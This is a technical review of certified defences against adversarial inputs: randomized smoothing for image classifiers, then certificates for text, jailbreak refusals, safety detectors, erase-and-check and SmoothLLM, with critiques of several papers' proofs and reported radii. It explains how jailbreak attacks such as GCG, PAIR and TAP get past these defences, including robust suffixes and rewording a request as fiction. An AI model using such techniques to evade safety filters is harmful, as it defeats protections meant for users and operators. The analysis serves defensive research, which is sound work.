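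For the proof, suppose the attacker moves the image x by δ. The noisy copies now come from a cloud centred on x + δ instead of x. The defender knows only that the base model answers A on some set of images that contains 99% of the cloud around x. In the worst case, that set contains as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ.

To build the worst set, take images in order of how much likelier they are in the first cloud than in the second, and stop when the set contains 99% of the first cloud. For two normal clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of δ. The worst set is therefore a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and moving the image towards it by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, reduces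 the probability of a vote for A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the vote for A from 99% to 91%, a change of length 1 can reduce it to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 can reduce it to 50%. Beyond that length, A may lose.

The proof makes no assumption about the base model, which may be a neural network of any size and design. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for smoothing, but with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius can't be made larger without more information about the base model, because one with a flat boundary would fit everything the defender knows and still fail just outside that radius.

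In deployment, the defender sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered, and computes the radius around that image. If the original image lies within the radius, the smoothed model would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius.

### One formula, two models

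The radius formula is the half-space formula that Ford and colleagues used, D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with the error rate μ equal to 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 1%, both give 1.16, but the number means something different for each model.

At least half of the noisy copies lie within 1.16 of an image that the base model gets wrong, so 1.16 is an upper limit on the typical distance to a failure. The smoothed model gives the same answer for every image closer than 1.16 to the original, which makes 1.16 a lower limit on the distance to a different answer. Both limits are exact if the base model is linear with two classes. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing then leaves the model unchanged, and that the certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

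A smoothed model can behave very differently from its base model. Suppose the base model is wrong about every image within a distance of 1 from a clean 32-by-32 photograph and right about all other images. With σ = 0.5, the noise moves the photograph a distance of about 28, so almost none of the noisy copies are close enough for the base model to get them wrong. The smoothed model therefore classifies the photograph correctly, with a large certified radius, although the base model gets the unaltered photograph wrong.

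Random noise can therefore support a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed model. A developer who certifies the smoothed model and then runs the base model to save computing power has no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) extends the method to models that predict numbers, but warns against using it where the output must match the base model's, as in physics simulations.

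### The cost of counting votes

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the guarantee as deterministic, which is correct if the defender knows p_A. But nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower limit for p_A at 99.9% confidence. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure issues no certificate. There is a 0.1% chance that the defender's random draws produce a false certificate.

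The sample size caps the radius. If all n copies receive the same class, the lower limit for p_A is 0.001^(1/n), or about 1 − 6.9/n. This is the same reasoning as for a clean test, with 99.9% confidence in place of 95%. The largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)):

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
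| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 1.9, even for a base model that gives the same answer to every image. Using ten times as many copies would add less than 0.3.

In 2019, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 photographs at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and trains a second model to estimate the radius without repeating all the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network by a linear function near each image and reports certification almost ten times as fast. But the theorem needs a true lower bound on p_A, so a shortcut preserves the guarantee only if the defender can also bound its error.

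A defender who wants an answer without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' model took 0.15 seconds per photograph. It abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the example with a radius of 1.16, a change of length 1.1 can reduce the vote for A to 55%. At 99.9% confidence with two classes, the model answers only if at least 67 of 100 copies agree, so it would abstain about 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it would almost always answer A. The certificate rules out a different answer, but a system that has to respond, such as one that steers a vehicle, may also need protection against abstentions.

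### Certified accuracy on photographs

Researchers compare smoothed models by their certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5.

An ordinary classifier makes a poor base model because it is usually trained on clean photographs, while the base model must classify noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an existing diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an existing classifier. The theorem applies unchanged because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base model.

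| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best model trained for smoothing, up to 2022 | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues' classifier was also trained on extra data, which accounts for an unknown part of the improvement. At a radius of 3.0, their method did much worse than the best specially trained model.

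These figures have since been surpassed. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images. They searched for the noise that caused the worst mistakes, trained the classifier on the results, and set new records for certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller collections. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses diffusion models to build its base models.

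### Why smoothing costs accuracy

Without smoothing, the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labelled 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Smoothing reduced this to 82.8% for the model behind their result at a radius of 0.5, 77.1% for the model at 1.0, and 60.0% for the model used at both 2.0 and 3.0. These figures are for unaltered photographs, so the defender loses accuracy even if nobody attacks.

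A one-dimensional example shows one cause. Suppose the correct class is A in a narrow band of width w and B everywhere else, and the base model makes no mistakes. A noisy input is most likely to stay inside the band when the original input is at the middle, where the probability is 2Φ(w/2σ) − 1. If w is less than about 1.35σ, this probability is below one half, so the smoothed model never answers A. The smoothing that removes thin regions of failure, as in smoothed analysis, also removes thin regions of correct answers.

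*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for some data, a given type of classifier can label everything correctly before smoothing but not after it. Gao and colleagues also analyse training on noisy images and find a noise threshold above which some ways of labelling the training images become impossible to learn. With fewer learnable labellings, accuracy on new images stays closer to accuracy on the training images, but both may fall. Skipping the noisy training doesn't avoid this, because smoothing did not work well without it in their experiments.

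### Other distances in high dimensions

So far, the size of a change has meant its length. Many studies of attacks instead limit the largest change to any single number, so the attacker can change every number by up to that much. A common limit is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

If an attacker changes each of d numbers by ε, the change has length ε√d. A radius of R therefore protects against changes of up to R/√d in every number. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, √d is about 388, so the radius of 1.16 allows changes of only 0.003, or about three-quarters of one brightness level. Certifying changes of 8 levels at 99% agreement would require a σ of about 5.2, more than five times the range from darkest to brightest.

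Could a different kind of noise do better? Three papers from February 2020 proved that it can't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each number from any symmetric continuous distribution with variance σ². They imagine a base model that adds up all the numbers in the image and decides by the total. Changing every number by ε moves the total by εd, but the noise spreads the total by only σ√d, so an ε of about σ/√d is enough to change the answer. The largest change per number that such noise can certify is at most

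(σ / (2√2 × √d)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, this is about 7.1σ/√d, compared with 2.3σ/√d for normal noise. The best independent noise could therefore certify at most about three times as much as normal noise. For σ = 0.5, that is still only 2.3 brightness levels.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They argue that noisy copies of the original image must be hard to tell apart from noisy copies of the altered one, because otherwise some base model could separate them and the answer would change. If an attacker can change every number, this requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d. To protect the same photographs against changes of 8 levels whenever the leading class is more than 50 percentage points ahead, the paper's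 bound requires noise with a typical size of at least 0.61 per number, on the scale from 0 to 1.

Strong noise is useless if it destroys the image, so the theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) requires that some classifier can still tell apart, after smoothing, images that were far apart before. Under that condition, the certified change per number again shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, even if the defender uses a different noise distribution for every image. The theorem covers any certificate that uses only the vote shares. A defender who measures more about the base model may do better, but the method the paper cites for this was 100 times slower.

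These results limit the radius for a given amount of noise, but larger images can often tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues compare the same picture at 56 by 56 and 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging each four-by-four block of the larger version produces the smaller one with a quarter of the noise, so σ could be four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the certified change per number would stay the same instead of shrinking. However, averaging discards fine detail, so this doesn't help a classifier that needs that detail to distinguish two classes.

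### Attacks on the smoothed model

An attack designed for the base model may fail against the smoothed model, because the correct class can still win the vote when the base model misclassifies the image itself. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack on the smoothed model. The attack draws noisy copies of the image, averages the probabilities that the base model gives the correct class, and follows the gradient that lowers this average.

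Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar attack that averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and found it ineffective. If an attacker lowers the probability of the correct class from 1% to 0.01% on one of ten noisy copies, the average logarithm falls by 0.46, which looks like good progress. But the average probability falls by only 0.001, and the vote stays the same because the classifier already assigned that copy to another class. The attack by Salman and colleagues uses the average probability, so it gains little from such changes.

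They tested the attack on Cohen and colleagues' models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. With one noisy copy per step, it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base model. Adding copies, up to about 128, made it stronger because they gave a better estimate of how the vote would change. It then found failures closer to the certified limits.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because every image that received a different answer lay outside the certified radius, apart from the 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The attack shows the gap between the changes that the certificate rules out and those that an attacker can find. Salman and colleagues also used the attack to train base models, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5.

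### When the noise is not random

The theorem assumes that the noise comes from a normal distribution. Computers usually produce this noise with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates numbers that look random. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) asked what an attacker could achieve by tampering with the generator without changing the image or the classifier.

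Their first attack replaced the normal distribution with another one. This badly distorted the certificates, but a defender could detect it fairly easily. The second attack changed one bit in every 64 inside PCG64, the default generator in the widely used NumPy software library. It made the defender's estimate of robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

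Such a certificate is false even though the proof is correct, because the votes no longer measure how the base model behaves under normal noise. If the bad noise avoids the regions where the model fails, the defender sees near-unanimous agreement and calculates too large a radius. The attacker needs access to the software that supplies the randomness, which someone who only submits images doesn't have. But this kind of tampering has happened in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator with a hidden weakness, and the generator became the default in a commercial encryption library.

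The theorem also requires inputs to which Gaussian noise can be added, such as an image's brightness values. Text requires other kinds of noise and measures of distance. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines the two approaches for inputs that contain both images and text.

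## Certificates for edited text

Gaussian noise can shift a pixel's brightness slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53 for example, but a token can't be shifted slightly. A language model identifies each token by its number in a fixed vocabulary. Tokens with adjacent numbers need not be similar, and adding 0.3 to a token's number doesn't produce another token. The model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and a defender could add Gaussian noise to that list. But the attacker swaps whole tokens, and a single swap can change the list a great deal. Researchers therefore smooth text by hiding or replacing random tokens, and measure an attack's size by how many tokens it changes.

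### The overlap argument

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) develops the method for images in which an attacker can change a few pixels to any colour. In each noisy copy, the defender keeps k randomly chosen pixels and hides, or ablates, the rest. Hidden pixels get a special "no information" value instead of black, because a visible pixel can also be black. The defender then takes a majority vote as before. The same method works for tokens.

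Suppose a prompt has n tokens, the attacker replaces r of them, and the defender keeps k. Imagine that the defender keeps the same positions in the original prompt and in the altered one. If none of the r altered positions is among them, the base model receives the same input both times and gives the same answer. The probability of this is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a single changed token, ρ is simply 1 − k/n. The two inputs can differ only in the remaining draws, so no class can gain or lose more than 1 − ρ of the vote.

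In the worst case, the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains it. With p_A and p_B as their shares of the vote on the original prompt, the answer is certain to stay the same if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

When there are only two classes, this is the same as p_A > 1/2 + (1 − ρ).

For a prompt of 200 tokens with 20 kept, ρ is 0.587 for five changed tokens. If 95% of the copies vote for A, the attacker can't reduce that share below 53.7%, so A still wins. With six changed tokens the limit falls to 47.7%, which is less than a majority, so the certified radius is five tokens.

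Since p_A can't exceed 1, the condition can hold only if ρ is above one half. The defender must therefore hide more than half of the prompt to certify even one changed token by majority vote. Readers can use this requirement to quickly check any published radius.

No proof based on the vote shares alone could give a stronger guarantee. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the defender masks each token independently, some base model loses exactly the amount that the argument allows. Such a model votes for A unless it sees one of the attacker's tokens.

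Levine and Feizi tested their method on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The smoothed model classified about 97% of the digits correctly when 45 pixels were kept, and the median certified radius was 8 pixels. Its accuracy fell to about 32% when only 5 pixels were kept. On ImageNet photographs, the median certified radius was 16 pixels, compared with 1 for a method that replaced pixels with random values.

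### Masked words and synonyms

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied ablation to text classifiers. Accuracy in classifying news items by topic was 96.2% with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked. Many of the words in a news item usually indicate its topic. Whether a sentence from a film review is positive may depend on one word, and accuracy on these sentences fell to 81.4% with 80% masked and to 49.6%, no better than guessing, with 90% masked. The highest reported median radius was five words for news and two for reviews.

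The method is meant to improve on the overlap bound. An attacker can take votes from A only where A had them, so the loss is at most β(1 − ρ), where β is A's share of the vote among copies that show an altered position. This is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimate it by averaging over random positions, and then use p_A in its place. Suppose 90% of copies vote for A and ρ is 0.59. With β = 0.9, the certificate guarantees A at least 53% of the vote, but an attacker who finds positions where β is 1 can reduce A's share to 49%.

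The reported radii also appear to be one word too large. With only 20% of the words masked, ρ is about 0.2 for one changed word, which rules out any certificate, yet the paper reports a median radius of 1 for the film reviews. The published procedure raises the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. If the experiments followed this procedure, the best medians should be four words for news and one for reviews.

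*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words instead of hiding them. The noise swaps each word for a random member of a set of up to 100 related words. The attacker may replace any word with one of its listed synonyms. If the sets for a word and its synonym share a fraction q of their members, the two random draws can be arranged to match with probability q. Multiplying these fractions over all the changed words gives ρ, and the certificate again requires a margin of 2(1 − ρ).

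This makes it possible to certify film reviews in which the attacker changes every word. In a 200-word review, an overlap of 99.9% per word gives ρ = 0.82, which is enough for a certificate, but an overlap of 99% gives 0.13, which is too low. The sets must therefore be almost identical, and many are identical by construction. If a word belongs to a chain of synonyms with fewer than 100 members, every word in the chain has the same set, so swapping one for another makes no difference to the noisy copies.

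The method certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018. An unprotected BERT classified 91% correctly, but only 20.1% under a synonym attack. Larger sets make the votes more stable but distort the text more. On a simpler network, certified accuracy rose from 65.6% with sets of 20 words to 81.2% with 100, then fell to 65.1% with 1,000.

The guarantee covers only synonyms on the defender's list. Zeng and colleagues object that attackers can use other lists, generate synonyms with a model, or misspell words. The guarantee also doesn't cover the meaningless suffixes that GCG adds to a request, because they aren't synonyms of anything in it.

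*CluCERT* (2025) applies synonym replacement to large language models. It first filters the input to keep its core meaning, then computes the radius on the filtered text. This radius covers the user's original prompt only if the defender can also bound how much the filtered text changes when an attacker edits that prompt.

### A jailbreak certificate that its own proof contradicts

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use ablation to certify refusals. Their defence always shows the model the developer's instructions and formatting, but hides random tokens in each copy of the user's message. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recognise harmful requests from the remaining fragments. The model's response to each copy counts as a vote to refuse or comply.

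Their proof uses the overlap argument and gives the margin derived above, 2(1 − ρ). But in the February 2026 version, both the theorem and the algorithm that computes the radii require a margin of only 1 − 2ρ. That is 1 less than the proof requires, and 1 is the largest margin a vote can have.

A simple example shows that the stated theorem is false. Suppose the base model complies whenever its input contains a certain trigger word and refuses otherwise. It refuses every copy of a harmful request without the trigger, so the margin is 1. The attacker then replaces one token with the trigger, and the defender keeps 70% of the tokens. Since ρ is 0.3, the theorem requires a margin of 0.4 and certifies the refusal. But 70% of the copies contain the trigger, so the smoothed model complies. The proven condition requires a margin of 1.4, but the margin cannot exceed 1.

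The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii the proof allows, assuming a long prompt and a nearly unanimous vote. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
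| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens in each copy, but the proof gives no guarantee at that rate. At 10%, it would cover six changed tokens if the model refused about 97% of the copies, but the model then does little better than guessing on the exam.

The wrong condition doesn't fully explain the reported radii either. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even if every sampled copy gets the same label, up to about 0.007% of all possible copies could still get a different one. The stated condition can therefore hold only if ρ is above 0.007%. With 70% of tokens kept, ρ falls below that at eight changed tokens, so no radius can exceed seven. Yet the paper reports a median radius of 8 for this setting and, in a separate comparison, averages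 of more than 14.

The prompts' length is another reason for doubt. Harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the two collections Cheng and colleagues used, are 8 to 33 tokens long and average about 16. For most of them, a radius of 28 would mean that the model refuses whatever the attacker writes in place of the request.

The paper also counts insertions and deletions among the changes the certificate covers, although its proof compares the two prompts position by position. Inserting one token at the start shifts all the others, so nearly every position may differ.

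These errors don't affect the measured attack success rates. GCG succeeded 84.2% of the time against the unprotected model and 1.2% of the time with the defence at 70%. These results are evidence that the defence stops attacks of the kind tested, but the certificate does not strengthen that evidence.

### Detectors with a low threshold

A defender can avoid hiding most of the prompt by giving up the majority vote. Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector, a model that reads a prompt and decides whether it is harmful. The smoothed detector flags a prompt when the share of noisy copies judged harmful exceeds a threshold τ. By the overlap argument, a flagged prompt stays flagged if

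p_A − (1 − ρ) > τ,

where p_A is now the share of copies judged harmful. If nearly all copies agree, ρ has to be only slightly larger than τ. With 70% of tokens kept and τ at 1%, three changed tokens are possible, since ρ is about 0.3³, or 2.7%.

A low threshold causes more false alarms on harmless prompts. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* uses a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, taken from Chen and colleagues, which blocks a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies is flagged. A detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless prompt would therefore block that prompt. The certificate does not limit these false alarms, because it covers only attempts to make a harmful prompt look safe.

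On AdvBench, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o to an average radius of 2.02 tokens. For a Llama 3 8B detector, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a reserved region at the end of the prompt. Both results come from replacing tokens at random instead of masking them. For the same vote share, replacement certifies at least as many changes as masking, though the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. But replacement may well lower the vote share, because a wrong token can mislead the detector, while a mask only hides the original.

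Testing can make randomised defences look much stronger than these certificates do. Chen and colleagues also built an attack that used knowledge of each defence and could add 20 tokens. It reduced most defences without randomness to nearly 0% robustness, while models with random masking or replacement still refused at least 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues doubt that those models are so robust, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean. They believe the noise makes the failures harder to find but doesn't remove them.

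### Changing text and image together

Some models read text and images together, and a harmless caption under a harmless picture can make a hateful meme. An attacker may alter both. Separate certificates for the text and the image do not together certify the pair, because each holds only if the other input stays fixed. Suppose the model classifies 90% of noisy copies as "unsafe", and permitted changes to either the text or the image can lower that share by up to 30 percentage points. Changing only one leaves the share at 60% or more, but changing both could bring it below half.

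*Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, from May 2026, bounds the combined loss. The defender replaces random tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image. For each noisy pair of text and image, the method computes how much more likely the pair is after the attack than before by multiplying the likelihood ratio for the text by the ratio for the image. It then takes pairs in order of that product to find the worst possible set of "unsafe" votes, as in the proof for images alone.

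The researchers tested a safety classifier on 400 memes whose text and image were each safe alone but unsafe together. For text added at the end, the average certified radii were:

| Method | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius of 3.76 in the last row assumes one added token and shrinks as the attacker adds more, so the row's two figures don't hold at the same time. With five or more added tokens, the method certified almost nothing even for an unchanged image. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. According to the paper, changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

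These averages come from 100 examples, chosen because at least one method could certify something about them, so they overstate the certificates a typical meme would get. The low threshold also increases the image radius. If the classifier flags only half of an image's noisy copies, a majority vote certifies nothing, but a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ certifies a radius of 3.9σ. The radii therefore can't be compared with those for ImageNet. Each example took about 500 seconds on a graphics processor.

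### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest possible threshold, a single harmful verdict, in a method called erase-and-check, which needs no random noise. The method works with any filter that labels text harmful or safe. It deletes up to d tokens from the prompt in every allowed way, then runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter labels any of them harmful, the method flags the prompt.

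To prove this, suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions omits exactly those tokens. That version is P, so the filter flags it.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The last column of the table is for a 16-token request with 20 tokens added, so n = 36 and d = 20.

| Position of the added tokens | Number of checks | Example |
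|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | at most nd + 1 | 531 |
| Scattered | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | about 55 billion |

With a small, fast filter, checking for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt for d = 2 and 28 seconds for d = 6. Attacks such as GCG normally add their tokens in one block, so the faster versions of the check cover them.

More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. A few deletions can make a harmless prompt look harmful, as when "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" becomes "How do I kill the". If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would flag about 2% of such prompts and 531 checks about 41%. The real filters did better than this for single blocks. Kumar and colleagues trained one, based on the small language model DistilBERT, to treat fragments of harmless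 prompts as harmless. With up to 30 deleted tokens, it still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster, and they tested only up to 12 deleted tokens.

A majority vote over the same shortened versions would give a weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues show that it could cover at most d/2 tokens added at the end, because many of the versions would still contain the attacker's tokens.

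They also tried checking a random 30% of the versions to save time. Each version then has only about a 30% chance of being checked, so the proof guarantees detection with a probability of only about 30%. In tests against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the shortcut detected more than 90% of harmful prompts, presumably because the filter also detects a request with a few of the attacker's tokens still attached. An attacker who knows about the shortcut could look for suffixes that make the filter miss the request until every added token is removed.

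### What the filter's accuracy measures

The certified accuracy of erase-and-check was 92% with Llama 2 and 100% with the DistilBERT filter. To find these figures, Kumar and colleagues ran the filters on plain harmful requests, with no attack and no deletions. Their theorem states that, for every addition α of at most d tokens,

E_P[method flags P + α] ≥ E_P[filter flags P],

where E_P is the average over harmful requests drawn from a stated distribution or list. The guarantee is worst-case over the added tokens and average-case over the requests. It has the same value for every d, since a larger d adds checks but doesn't change how the filter judges P.

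An attacker also chooses the harmful request P. Llama 2 missed 8% of the plain requests, and an attacker who sends one of those may not need to add any tokens. The DistilBERT filter caught all 120 test requests. If these were independent draws, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 2.5%, but that limit would apply only to requests like those in AdvBench, which also supplied the filter's training examples. Most AdvBench requests are direct commands to produce something harmful. If an attacker rewords a request as fiction or splits it into innocent-looking questions, the result is a different P, and the theorem gives no protection if the filter misses it.

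Both filters are now old, but the proof also applies to a newer one. In 2026 tests by Cheng and colleagues, GCG succeeded against erase-and-check 12.4% of the time, and TAP, which rewrites the whole prompt, succeeded 14.1% of the time. Both results are consistent with the theorem. GCG can succeed when the filter misses the plain request or the suffix is longer than d. TAP can succeed because its rewritten prompt may not contain the original request for erase-and-check to find.

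## SmoothLLM and the assumption that attacks are fragile

The certificates for edited text limit how much an attacker may change but assume nothing about how the attacker chose the changes. SmoothLLM, the voting defence that Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the observation that the suffixes GCG adds to harmful requests usually stop working when a few of their characters change.

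SmoothLLM handles each prompt in four steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q% of the characters in each. "Swap" noise replaces scattered characters with random ones, "patch" noise replaces one unbroken run of characters, and "insert" noise adds random characters.
2. The base model answers every copy.
3. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks.
4. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those at random. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

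The noise covers the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins or whether there is one.

### What the vote does to the odds

Let α be the probability that a single noisy copy stops the attack. The defence success probability (DSP) is the chance that at least half of the N copies do. For even N, this is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

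Each term is the probability that exactly t copies stop the attack.

| One copy stops the attack (α) | DSP with 10 copies | DSP with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

The figures for α = 50% are above one half because a tie counts as a success for the defence. Otherwise, voting makes the more likely outcome on a single copy even more likely. If an attack survives the noise on 80% of copies, answering a single noisy copy stops it 20% of the time, but a vote of ten stops it only 3% of the time, and larger votes stop it even less often.

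These probabilities are per submission. SmoothLLM draws new noise each time, so an attacker can retry the same prompt. At α = 70%, an attacker who submits it 20 times has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. At α = 90%, even 1,000 submissions give only a 14% chance.

### Putting a number on fragility

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. With fewer changes it always works. The calculation for swap noise then has two parts. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the noise picks M of the m positions. The probability that exactly i of those are in the suffix is

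h(i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

A random replacement may happen to be the character that was already there. With an alphabet of v characters this has probability 1/v, so the chance that at least k of the i characters really change is

g(i) = Σ C(i, j) × (1 − 1/v)^j × (1/v)^(i − j), summed over j from k to i.

Multiplying the two and adding up over every i from k to the smaller of M and m_S gives

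α = Σ h(i) × g(i).

The June 2024 version of the paper has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i) in the first part. That must be a misprint, because C(M, i) would put α below one in 50,000 for the prompt lengths in the paper, while the paper's charts show the defence succeeding.

GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. With 10% noise, 16 characters are replaced in each copy. The correct formula, with an alphabet of 100 characters, then gives:

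| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One copy stops the attack (α) | DSP with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 79% | 99% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% |
| 12 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% |

The paper's charts cover k = 2, 5 and 8, where the defence does well at this noise level. If the attacker finds a suffix that still works after 11 changes, the same defence almost always fails.

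### A premise about the attacker's text

The probability formula is correct, and Robey and colleagues call the result a certificate. Unlike the certificates for images and edited text, it covers only k-unstable suffixes. The defender can't control k because it depends on the text the attacker writes. An attacker who knows about the noise will look for a suffix with a large k, or for a prompt with no fragile part.

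The votes can't support a true certificate at the usual noise levels. By the overlap argument, certifying a majority vote against even one changed character requires noise that replaces more than half of the prompt, and the original tests replaced at most 20%.

The proof also has a smaller gap. The definition of k-unstable concerns changes to the suffix while the harmful request stays intact, but SmoothLLM alters the request too, and the proof assumes that this makes no difference. Altering the request should usually help the defender, since a garbled request is harder to answer, but Best-of-N jailbreaking shows that noise in the request can occasionally help the attacker.

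### The original results

The first tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are dated. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. With swap noise and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even with two copies and 10% swap noise, the rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

In the two-copy result, the attack succeeds only if both copies are jailbroken, so a single noisy copy of the Vicuna prompts must have been jailbroken at least 13.9% of the time. Yet the paper's chart of suffix fragility shows a success rate below 1% at this noise level. An appendix says the chart comes from runs of SmoothLLM with two to ten copies. If so, it reflects the effect of voting as well as the fragility of the suffixes. Some of the 13.9% may also be false positives, because the judge for GCG counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak,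 including complaints that the prompt made no sense.

PAIR, which rewrites the whole request in readable language, did much better against SmoothLLM. Its success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, though it fell further on GPT-3.5, from 76% to 12%. A perplexity filter, a much simpler defence that blocks text a language model finds improbable, did less well than SmoothLLM against PAIR. But it was as good against GCG, the attack that SmoothLLM stopped most completely.

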